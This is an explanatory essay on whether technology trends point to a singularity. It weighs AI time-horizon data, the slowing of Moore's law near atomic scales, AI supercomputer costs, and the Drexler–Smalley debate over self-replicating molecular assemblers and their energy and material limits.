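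The first of those dates was clearly wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, three months after the date predicted for an infinite horizon. The date for *q* = 2 is harder to check, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit. Those tasks would barely distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

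A slower acceleration remains possible. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days for the part since 2023 and 89 days for the part since 2024. These periods overlap, so a single speed-up could produce the same pattern as steady acceleration. If the horizon had doubled every seven months until the start of 2024 and every three months after that, the period since 2023 would include one slow year and so would also give an intermediate figure. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, which is mild evidence against continuing acceleration, though that estimate is for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

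The case for a single change of slope is better in the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The best score then rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Growth has therefore stayed close to its new rate for more than two years since it sped up.

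An index like this cannot provide a singularity date, because its scale is a convention. Replacing each score *x* with 1/(200 − x) would keep all models below 200 in the same order. But if the original scores rose 15 points a year, the new index would become infinite in late 2028, even though the models would be the same. Time horizons are less arbitrary, since an hour of human work has a meaning outside the test.

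### How curves could count singularities

None of these studies properly tested whether several trends share one singularity date or have separate ones. Doing so would require fitting all the series twice, once with a common date and once with a date for each series, and then checking whether the separate dates improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Pedersen's first attempt did half of this test and found no common date.

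Estimated singularity dates can differ without being statistically distinguishable. If two estimates had independent standard errors of twenty years each, they would have to be about 55 years apart to differ significantly at the usual 5% level. When the errors are too large to date even one singularity usefully, getting six different years from six trends is not evidence that there would be six separate singularities.

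The six data series on information technology also do not provide six independent candidates for a singularity date. Calculations per dollar are calculations divided by price, so if computing speed became infinite at some date while machines still had an ordinary price, speed per dollar would become infinite on the same date. The same is true of storage and transmission, so the six series could contain at most three separate dates unless prices themselves went to zero or infinity. There may be fewer than three, since computing, storage and transmission have all drawn on the same advances in electronics.

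Calendar time may also be the wrong horizontal axis. Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and a colleague later compared Moore's law with Wright's law, on which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. MIT News reported that the two fitted past data equally well. When production grows exponentially, both laws predict an exponential fall in cost, but their predictions differ if production growth speeds up or slows down. Under Wright's law, if costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and the doublings start to come every two years instead of every four, costs will fall by 20% every two years instead of every four. An investment boom could therefore speed up several unrelated trends in the same years and shift their fitted singularity dates, which would shift again when the boom ended.

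## What happens to Moore's law when transistors approach the size of atoms?

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, plotted the number of components on recent chips and predicted that it would double every year until 1975. It did, and he then revised his prediction to a doubling every two years. Much of the growth since has come from making transistors smaller, which cannot go on forever because transistors are made of atoms.

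People now use the name "Moore's law" for at least four trends, which slowed at different times and for different reasons.

| Trend | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.7 years (1998–2010) | About 7 years (planned for 2026–2038) |
| Clock speed | 2.2 years (1981–2000) | Hardly any growth since the early 2000s |
| Computations per unit of energy | 1.6 years (1946–2009) | 2.4 years (AI supercomputers, 2019–2025) |
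| Computations per dollar | 1.2 years (the 25 years to about 2015) | 2.5 years (AI supercomputers, 2019–2025) |

Both density figures come from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops future chip technology with the large manufacturers. Wccftech's *Sub-1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034* describes an imec chart on which logic density grew by 50% a year from 1998 to 2010 and more slowly afterwards. The figures for AI supercomputers follow from growth rates that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated for the largest systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The two columns compare different kinds of machine, so small differences between them mean little.

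### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on an electrode called the gate turns the current through a channel on or off. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out how to shrink this switch without overheating the chip. The power a transistor uses to switch is roughly C·V²·f, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is how many times it switches per second.

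In Dennard scaling, a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by a factor *s*. Its capacitance also falls by *s*, and it can switch *s* times as often, so its power falls by *s*². Its area falls by *s*² too, so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. With *s* equal to √2, each new generation of chips had twice as many transistors in the same area, running 41% faster, without giving off more heat.

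Shrinking transistors without increasing the heat per square millimetre depended on lowering the voltage, which has a limit unrelated to transistor size. At room temperature, cutting the current through an ordinary transistor to a tenth takes a change of at least 60 millivolts in the gate voltage, so cutting it to a hundred-thousandth takes at least 0.3 volts. As supply voltages came down, more current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. But if the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks as before, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

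The insulating layer under the gate caused a further leak. Electrons can pass through a barrier that they lack the energy to climb, an effect called quantum tunnelling. For a simple barrier of thickness *d*, the probability is about

exp(−2d·√(2mφ) / ħ)

where *m* is the electron's effective mass in the material, φ is the energy it lacks, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Because *d* is in the exponent, small changes matter a great deal. Taking 0.2 nanometres off a layer of silicon dioxide, less than the width of an atom, raises the tunnelling current about tenfold.

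Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, but soon levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz. Transistors kept shrinking, so manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Many tasks ran faster when several cores shared them, but heat remained a problem. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* uses the term "dark silicon" for the large blocks of a chip that then had to stay switched off at any given moment because the whole chip would otherwise get too hot.

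Clock speed therefore stopped rising while transistors were still hundreds of atoms long.

### What "2 nanometres" refers to

The names of manufacturing processes suggest that transistors have almost reached atomic size. According to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production with its 2-nanometre process, N2, in the last quarter of 2025. Silicon atoms in a crystal are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so a part 2 nanometres wide would be about eight atoms across.

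The number in a process name such as "2-nanometre" now identifies a generation of manufacturing technology. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, the number has matched neither the gate length nor any other dimension since about the 22- and 28-nanometre generation.

Two dimensions are more informative. One is the gate pitch, the distance from the middle of one gate to the middle of the next, which determines how closely transistors can stand side by side. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, complained that TSMC's conference paper on N2 gave no pitches. Intel reports a gate pitch of 50 nanometres for 18A, its process in the same class. That is twenty-five times the 2 nanometres the class name suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists the same gate pitch for Intel's two preceding processes.

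Gate length, the distance that current travels under the gate, is smaller but also well above 2 nanometres. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast published by the engineering society IEEE, sets it at 14 nanometres for the 2-nanometre generation, according to *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025). *Wafer-Level 1/f Noise Characterization of Scaled P-Type Nanosheets* (2026) reports that a research transistor imec built at a 48-nanometre gate pitch had a gate about 19 nanometres long in microscope images. The first figure is a target and the second comes from a laboratory device, so the gates in TSMC's and Intel's products may differ from both.

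### How many doublings are left

If every length on a chip shrinks by √2, each transistor takes half the area and density doubles. The number of doublings between a gate pitch *p* and a final length *a* is therefore

n = 2·log₂(p/a)

A natural choice for *a* is silicon's lattice constant, 0.543 nanometres, the width of the smallest repeating cube in the crystal. Starting from 50 nanometres, n = 2·log₂(92) ≈ 13. At two years each, thirteen doublings would last until about 2052. Taking the "2 nanometres" label literally would give fewer than four doublings.

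Neither answer is realistic, because after the thirteen doublings a gate, its insulation and the contacts that carry current in and out would all have to fit into the width of one crystal cell. Working devices have problems in several places at once long before that.

When the gate is long, tunnelling from one end of the channel to the other is negligible compared with ordinary leakage. With a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass a fifth of a free electron's, the formula above gives about twelve times as much tunnelling for every nanometre by which the channel is shortened. Shortening it from 12 nanometres to 6 would multiply tunnelling by about three million. Real barriers are more complicated, but tunnelling still rises steeply as the channel gets shorter.

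The channel also has to be thin compared with its length, or the gate loses control over the current deep inside it. Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026), in *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, simulated a silicon channel 4.5 nanometres thick and found that it kept working down to a gate length of about 12 nanometres. Gate lengths well below 10 nanometres would require silicon less than 3 nanometres thick, in which electrons move less easily.

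Such thin layers also make transistors less alike. A silicon sheet 5 nanometres thick has about 37 layers of atoms, so one layer too many or too few changes its thickness by less than 3%. In a 2-nanometre sheet, the same error changes it by nearly 7%. Impurities are a bigger problem because their number varies at random. If the channels on a chip contain an average of one stray impurity atom each, about 37% will have none and 26% will have two or more. A designer can compensate for a slow transistor, but not easily for billions that differ unpredictably from their neighbours.

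Laboratories have still made much shorter gates. Intel (2024) showed silicon transistors with a gate length of 6 nanometres, but Semiconductor Digest notes that it built them at a gate pitch of 45 nanometres. That leaves 39 nanometres for everything else, so shortening the gate further would have saved very little space.

The contacts take up much of that space and keep the gate pitch from shrinking. Xi and colleagues simulated transistors with channels of molybdenum disulphide, which forms sheets about 0.7 nanometres thick. A single sheet still carried enough current with a gate of about 4 nanometres. But the gate pitch could not go below about 36 nanometres, the same limit as for silicon, because smaller contacts have higher resistance.

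The formula gives 0.95 doublings for a reduction in gate pitch from 50 nanometres to 36. That is all that would remain if density could grow only by shrinking everything in proportion to the gate pitch, compared with thirteen doublings in the atomic calculation. The figure of 36 nanometres is a judgement based on the contacts that engineers can foresee. A better contact would lower it, but even a pitch of 25 nanometres would allow only two doublings in total.

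Past forecasts are a reason for caution about when shrinking will end. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported that the industry expected further shrinking to no longer be economical by 2021. Engineers working on the IRDS later moved the end to about 2024, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. They expected that there would be no room left for the contacts and that channel length would stop falling at around 12 nanometres. Both dates were too early for gate pitch, which imec still expects to fall slightly in the 2030s. The physical reasoning has held up better, as newer IRDS figures give a gate length of 12 nanometres for both 2031 and 2037.

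### Denser chips without smaller transistors

The industry's plans no longer rely mainly on shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives two dimensions for each coming generation, the gate pitch and the cell height. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small blocks of a few transistors each, and all the cells in a set have the same height. Gate pitch times cell height is therefore a good guide to the area a piece of logic needs. The last column below is calculated from this product.

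| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Density grows 3.2-fold in twelve years, doubling about every seven years. If it doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would grow 64-fold. The gate pitch contributes a factor of only 1.2, and the cell height contributes a factor of 2.6.

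Chipmakers can shorten cells in several ways. N2 already uses a gate-all-around design, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all four sides. This gives the gate better control of the channel and lets designers choose the channel's width. Moving the power supply to the back of the chip frees space for signal wires at the front. Imec expects manufacturers to start stacking the two kinds of transistor that every logic circuit needs on top of each other, instead of side by side, from about 2033. Such stacks already exist in laboratories. According to SemiWiki, Intel presented a stacked inverter, the simplest logic circuit, with a gate pitch of 45 nanometres in 2026.

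Transistor density is rising no faster in the latest commercial processes than in the roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* lists a density gain of 15% for N2 over its predecessor, and 7% to 10% for the next major process, A16. At 15% a step, density doubles after five steps. These figures are for a typical mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits, and would be somewhat higher for logic alone.

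Stacking could go beyond two transistors. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* proposes dividing a system into tiers with different functions, an approach called CMOS 2.0. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that only the densest logic would then need the most expensive process, while memory and power management could use cheaper ones. This would save money and shorten the connections between processor and memory, which often limit speed more than the processor does.

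But stacking is a poor way to keep up an exponential. A second layer doubles the density, doubling it again takes two more, and ten doublings take 1,024 layers in total. The heat from all of them has to leave through roughly the same surface. More layers also require more manufacturing steps. Flash memory makers have stacked their cells for years, and according to SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper*, the Korean company SK Hynix needed 30% more process steps to add almost 35% more layers between two recent generations, so the number of layers per step rose by only about 4%.

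Cost has also become a limit. The price of a chip factory has tended to double about every four years, which manufacturers could afford as long as each factory produced far more transistors than the last. Jones examined a widespread report that TSMC would charge $30,000 for an N2 wafer (the silicon disc from which chips are cut). A 3-nanometre wafer cost less than $20,000, so the price would rise by more than half for 15% more transistors, and the cost per transistor would rise by at least 30%. Jones thought the report exaggerated the price, but the new wafer would have to cost less than $23,000 just to keep the cost per transistor level.

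By the time van Gerven (2024) reported on imec's plans in *CMOS goes 3D*, the power and performance benefits of each new chip generation had been shrinking for more than ten years while costs rose.

### How much energy a computation must use

Energy per operation has a lower limit that does not depend on transistors. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room.

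Present machines are far from the Landauer limit. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, could perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and drew about 300 megawatts. It therefore used 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, about 500 million times the limit. The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, and at that rate they would need 69 years to reach the limit.

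The comparison overstates how much conventional chips can improve, because ordinary circuits erase many bits during one 16-bit operation. If they erase a thousand, the gap closes in 45 years. Conventional transistors cannot get close to the Landauer limit anyway, because they work by charging and discharging a gate, which takes about C·V² of energy. With the IRDS dimensions and supply voltage (0.65 volts) for a high-density transistor of 2025, this is roughly 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 9,000 times the limit, for a single switch without any wiring.

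In the same roadmap, the voltage falls only to 0.60 volts by 2037, because the rule of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current still applies. The lower voltage and the smaller dimensions planned for that year reduce the energy needed to charge the gate by a factor of about 1.6 in twelve years. At the recent pace of 34% a year, that reduction would take eighteen months.

Most of the remaining gains must therefore come from sources other than the transistor, such as shorter wires, less movement of data, arithmetic with fewer bits, and circuits specialised for one kind of task. These gains may be large, but their size depends on what the chip computes, so no single figure for the efficiency left in conventional chips would hold for all uses. The gains from specialisation are also limited, because a chip that does little except multiply matrices, the main operation in AI, already has most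 of them.

### Better chips or more money

The computing power available for AI has grown fast even though density, clock speed and efficiency are all growing more slowly than they once did. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, doubling every nine months.

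They attribute this growth equally to the number of chips per system and the performance of each chip, which both grew 1.6-fold a year. Performance per chip grew faster than the 1.38-fold a year for AI chips in general at the same 16-bit precision, probably because the largest systems use the best chips available.

Counting chips overstates how much the technology improved, because the chips also became more expensive. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, faster than the number of chips, so performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance (ln 1.9 / ln 2.5) and cheaper computation for 30%. Power consumption doubled every year, which by the same measure accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

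Pilz and colleagues estimate that most of their cost figures are within a factor of three of the true value, and their data cover only 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputing capacity. But an error of the same factor every year would not affect the growth rate, and the split would have to be badly wrong for better chips to be the main source of growth.

Making more chips also requires more factories. TechNode reports that five of TSMC's plants were due to start producing 2-nanometre chips in 2026, the fastest expansion in the company's history. Such expansion can continue for some years after transistors stop shrinking, but spending is also limited. Colossus cost about $7 billion. If costs grow 1.9-fold a year, its successor in 2040 would cost about $106 trillion, close to the present output of the world economy. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the tightest constraint before then,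 because the trend implies a system needing 9 gigawatts in 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

If spending stopped growing, performance would still improve 1.3-fold a year, but its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to two and a half years. A plot of total performance alone would show a sharp break, even though the technology was still improving at the same rate.

### Whether another technology takes over

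Kurzweil divides the history of computing into five paradigms, the latest being integrated circuits, and holds that a new paradigm takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. On this view, shrinking transistors is one S-curve in a series, and computing power would keep growing exponentially after it ends, as it did after vacuum tubes.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) objected that believers in the singularity treat it as certain that Moore's law will be rescued in this way. Engineers, he wrote, had never denied that the law would meet physical limits, and they were wondering nervously whether nanotechnology could prolong it. He added that the law had been so accurate partly because the industry had adopted it as a plan and spent enormous sums on fulfilling it. The trend may not continue once that spending is no longer profitable.

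Nordmann also criticised applying Moore's law to other fields. His example is the "lab on a chip", which can take more and more measurements from a single drop of blood. Some people expected this to produce a second Moore's law that would transform medical diagnosis. But doctors already had more data than they could use, and progress depended on slower fields such as pathology and physiology, so the number of measurements could double every two years while diagnosis improved much more slowly.

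He was too pessimistic about the timing, or at least the engineers he cited were. In 2008 many of them feared that the end was near, but density has grown a great deal since. The record supports his main point. Clock speeds stalled more than twenty years ago, and no new kind of switch has restarted their growth. Kurzweil could reply that his claim concerns calculations per dollar, which kept improving because chips gained more cores. But those cores used more of the same transistors, and adding them did not restore the old pace.

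The best-studied successors to silicon do not look likely to keep Moore's law going either. On imec's roadmap, channels made of atomically thin materials arrive only with the A2 generation around 2041, after silicon has reached its limits. Xi and colleagues found that the versions built so far perform worse than silicon, and that those made on production lines perform worse than those made in laboratories. This is normal for a young technology, but it means that no replacement for silicon is ready yet.

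Even if Kurzweil is right, a succession of paradigms would not give Moore's law a breaking point. If a new technology arrived every twenty years, each with a ceiling a thousand times higher than the last, the series of S-curves would look over the long run like a smooth exponential with a doubling time of two years. The doubling time would shrink only if successors came at ever shorter intervals or brought ever larger gains. That is an additional claim, and the end of the previous technology provides no evidence for it.

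Exponential growth in computing can also continue without a new paradigm, because it arises on three levels: the chips, the systems built from them, and the people who use those systems. If chips improve by 20% a year and systems contain 50% more of them each year, total performance grows by 80%. A slowdown on one level then shows up only partly in the total. The levels also depend on each other. More chips help only if the work can be divided among them, and when a fraction *p* of a task must run step by step, *n* processors speed it up by

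1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If *p* is 10%, no number of processors can make the task more than ten times faster. Large datasets are easier to divide because each processor can take its own share, which is why companies can use 200,000 chips to train one AI model. But they could not pay for those chips without a growing market, and the number of users also follows an S-curve.

This explains well why computing kept growing after clock speeds stalled. It is less reassuring as a forecast, because each level has its own limit, and spending has lately been the fastest-growing level.

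As transistors have approached the size of atoms, their density has taken longer to double, each step has become smaller, and prices have risen. The trend is saturating rather than speeding up abruptly. A sudden speedup in progress at atomic dimensions would have to come from something else, such as a way of building things atom by atom.

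## Would manufacturing with atomic precision be a breaking point of its own?

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects with every atom in a specified place. People use "atomic-scale precision" to mean features only a few atoms wide, control over where each atom goes, or control fast enough to produce useful amounts. Achieving one of these does not bring the others, so advances in chipmaking won't necessarily lead to atomically precise manufacturing. Chipmakers can grow layers a few atoms thick, but they can't choose where a stray impurity atom ends up in a transistor. A scanning probe microscope, which moves a very sharp needle across a surface, can put one atom in a chosen place but may take minutes to do it.

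### Extrapolating precision

In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi charted the accuracy of machine tools and projected it into the future. His chart, which engineers have called the Moore's law of machining, projected accuracies for 2020 of better than 200 nanometres for ordinary machining, about 5 nanometres for precision machining, and better than 0.3 nanometres for the finest methods. The last figure is roughly the distance between neighbouring atoms in a solid. But polishing a mirror until no bump is taller than an atom does not control where each atom goes.

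*A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's review of the US government's nanotechnology programme, makes a similar extrapolation for chips. The newest factories then made wires 90 nanometres wide. If the smallest dimension kept halving every five years, industry would reach atomic scale in about 40 years, since eight halvings turn 90 nanometres into 0.35. The committee warned that silicon transistors would stop working before then, and progress has been slower than the extrapolation. Four halvings in the twenty years since would have shortened the committee's example of a 40-nanometre transistor gate to 2.5 nanometres, but the industry's target for the current generation is 14.

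If either trend had continued, it would have stopped at the scale of atoms, because no part can be accurate to half an atom. Richard Feynman (1959) observed in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* that a machine 100 atoms high needs to be correct only to within half a percent to be exactly as high as the next one. Machines this small could be perfect copies of each other, unlike large machines, which always differ slightly. This is a real and useful threshold, because small inaccuracies no longer build up when one machine makes another, but crossing it doesn't make anything faster.

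### From tiny hands to machines that copy themselves

Feynman's lecture also contains an early scheme for multiplying machines, based on the remote-controlled hands that workers use to handle radioactive material. An operator would use them to build ten sets of hands at a quarter of the original size, each of those would build ten more at a sixteenth, and so on. After six steps there would be a million sets at about 1/4,000 of the original size.

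The number of machines in this scheme grows exponentially, but their total volume shrinks. Each step multiplies the number by 10 and divides the volume of each machine by 64, which leaves about 16% of the previous total. Feynman was pleased with this because the material would cost almost nothing. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would contain less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe. But the growth stops when the hands can get no smaller. Feynman treated arranging single atoms as a separate, "final question" for the distant future, and he saw nothing in physics against it as long as the result was chemically stable. According to Physics Today, the scientific literature hardly mentioned the lecture until the 1980s.

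To keep multiplying, the smallest machines have to build others of their own size. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed such a machine in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his calculation. His "assembler" is a box with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring it molecules, and a tape carries the instructions for where to put them. The arm is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so it could move about fifty million times as often. Drexler assumed only a million movements a second, which he compared to a person moving an arm once a minute. He estimated that a complete self-copying system, including a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and he allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, a billion-atom system would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just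 under 17 minutes.

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, which is why the copying matters so much.

| Method | Time to assemble one gram of carbon |
|---|---|
| One tip, one atom per second | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years |
| One tip, a million atoms per second | 1.6 billion years |
| A billion tips, a million atoms per second each | 1.6 years |
| One of Drexler's machines, copying itself | 13 hours |

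The second and last rows both start with a single machine working at the same speed. In the last row, there are 68 billion machines after ten hours, but together they weigh only 1.4 milligrams. Their total mass reaches a gram after about 46 doublings and a tonne after 20 more, which take less than six hours.

The third row shows a way to get large numbers of tips without self-copying. Chip factories already make billions of tiny parts at once, and they might one day make tips the same way. Output would then grow only as fast as people built factories, so the pace would not change suddenly.

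Ordinary industry also copies itself, since factories make the machines for new factories, but it does so slowly. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle suggest that an industrial park or machine shop might take months to a year to reproduce itself, so a millionfold expansion, or twenty doublings, would take 2 to 20 years. They give 200,000 seconds for the same expansion with Drexler-type machines, but twenty doublings of 1,000 seconds each take only 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

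Drexler's argument therefore does describe a kind of breaking point that the computing curves lacked. The growth rate changes for a known reason, from doubling in months to doubling in minutes. The new growth is still exponential, so it has no finite-time singularity. The number of assemblers doubles, but copying alone would not improve their design.

### How fast and how accurate the copying must be

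A machine of *N* atoms that places *r* atoms per second copies itself in N/r seconds. If Drexler's billion-atom machine placed one atom per second, each copy would take 32 years, and the machines would take about 1,450 years to reach a total mass of one gram. The machine would have to place 32 atoms per second to double once a year, which is at the slow end of the range for ordinary industry. So self-copying produces a break only if the machine is also fast for its size.

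Errors matter for the same reason. If each placement goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of a flawless copy is

(1 − ε)^N ≈ exp(−ε·N)

For half of all billion-atom copies to be flawless, the error rate per atom placed, ε, must be below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. At one error per million placements, the average copy would have a thousand misplaced atoms. The National Research Council pointed out that errors also add up in self-assembly, in which molecules move into place through random motion. Each step adds its own errors, and beyond some level of complexity hardly any product works.

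The requirement is less strict than it looks, because a machine can have spare parts and many misplaced atoms would do no harm. Even if only one new copy in ten works, the population still grows by 10% per cycle as long as the old machines keep working, and it doubles about every two hours instead of every 17 minutes. This assumes that something can detect and remove the failed copies.

The fastest bacteria copy themselves about as quickly as Drexler's machine would, doubling every 15 to 20 minutes (Freitas 2000, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*). Companies have grown microbes in tanks for generations, but this has not caused a break in manufacturing, because microbes make few of the things people want. Fast self-copying is therefore not enough either. The growth is valuable only if the machines can also make computers, engines and solar cells. Whether they could is a question about chemistry,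 and it led to the best-known dispute in the field.

### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that Drexler's robots would never exist. His argument, which Finney (2001) excerpted on a mailing list, starts from the fact that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby. To add one atom, a robot would have to control the others too, with a finger for each, but the reaction happens in a space only about a nanometre wide. The fingers would be too fat to fit because they are made of atoms themselves. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might cling to a finger instead of staying where the robot put it.

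Baum (2003) introduced the two men's letters on the subject in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, which he calls mechanosynthesis. The atoms inside each molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so they don't need separate fingers to hold them. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) do precise chemistry without fingers.

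Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but used it to argue against him. Known enzymes work in water, so they cannot make anything that water would destroy. Living things cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler's machines worked like enzymes, they would share these limits, and if they worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had developed.

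Drexler replied that machines would do what water does in a cell. In solution, molecules meet at random, so chemists have to prevent unwanted reactions. A machine could keep the wrong molecules apart. For well-chosen reactants, he expected a million reactions per second, with the reliability of a computer's switches. Smalley agreed that something would happen when a robot arm pushed two molecules together, but said it usually wouldn't be the desired reaction. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

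Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley attacked a design that Drexler did not defend. The discussion should have begun with the length of the list of workable reactions, which is harder to settle by argument. Neither Smalley's analogies nor Drexler's calculations for selected reactions can show whether the list is long enough. A short list might still be enough for valuable products, such as a catalyst or a sensor. A self-copying machine needs a much longer one, because it has to make all of its own parts. If it can't make an essential part, somebody has to supply that part, and the doubling time then depends on the supplier.

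Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections apply to mechanosynthesis, not to self-replication, which bacteria prove is possible. But Drexler's version depends on mechanosynthesis to build things that bacteria can't, so the objections would still matter if they were sound.

The National Research Council's committee considered the same question three years later and declined to take a side. It found that Drexler had based his arguments on accepted science, but that they concerned tools nobody could yet build, and that experiments had not demonstrated many of the main ideas. Researchers can use a computer model to show that a structure would be stable without learning how to make it. Whether there would be a breaking point depends on the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such systems,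 and the committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict these.

The committee's review called the work "visionary engineering analysis" and compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and to current studies of space elevators. The first rocket reached orbit in 1957, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't show whether the idea will work. The committee wanted to fund researchers who could connect the theory to experiments. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, emphasised this part of the review.

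### What would end the doubling

Even if the chemistry works, energy could limit growth. Freitas assumes that converting biological material into machines takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and a similar figure for other raw materials would make that limit severe. A kilogram of machines that doubles in 1,000 seconds needs 100 kilowatts, so a tonne needs 100 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. About five hours after reaching a tonne, the machines would need roughly 20 terawatts, which is what all of humanity uses. Sunlight would not help much. By Freitas's figures, clear noon sunshine supplies at most 400 watts of visible light per square metre, so each kilogram would need at least 250 square metres even if it wasted none of that light.

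All this energy eventually turns into heat, which also causes errors. Freitas cites a 10-nanometre force sensor that gives a false reading 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvin, near room temperature, but 3% of the time at 500 kelvin. He considers arms that move a hundred times faster than Drexler's, which might allow a small machine to copy itself in one second, but concludes that the extra heat and lost reliability probably rule this out.

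His main subject is a worst case in which such machines escape and consume all life on Earth. If they had already spread everywhere and copied themselves every 100 seconds, they would finish in about two hours, ignoring the heat they would give off. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, they would take about 20 months. Machines that started from a single point and drifted with the wind would need more than three weeks just to get around the world.

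Raw materials are another limit. The designs Freitas examined contain 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, compared with 0.2% in the human body, which he takes as typical of living things. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long, which would turn Drexler's 17 minutes into 11 hours. A factory could buy its sulphur, but then it could not keep growing much faster than the mines and refineries that supply it.

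Drexler later moved away from free-roaming replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he argued that systems which do not copy themselves are simpler and more efficient for molecular manufacturing. This doesn't remove the breaking point, because the desktop factories he described in his letters to Smalley can build more factories, even though none of the specialised machines inside them copies itself. Freitas reports that Drexler calculated such a system would take about 1,000 seconds to make its own mass, the same as the assembler of 1986. Unlike that assembler, a factory needs power, prepared chemicals and an owner who wants another factory.

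With either design, growth follows an S-curve with a very steep start. A small sample could become tonnes within a day, but further growth would have to wait for power stations, cooling and mines. How long the fast phase lasts depends on how much of that infrastructure the machines can build themselves.

### Where the work stands

Researchers have placed individual atoms since 1989, when Don Eigler at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Such arrangements usually hold together only at very low temperatures. In 2008 a group in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to swap silicon and tin atoms on a surface at room temperature, and wrote the letters "Si" with about a dozen atoms in roughly an hour and a half. At that speed, a billion-atom machine would take about 14,000 years to build. In 2016 a group at Delft built a one-kilobyte memory by moving gaps in a layer of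 chlorine atoms, which required thousands of precise moves at liquid-nitrogen temperature.

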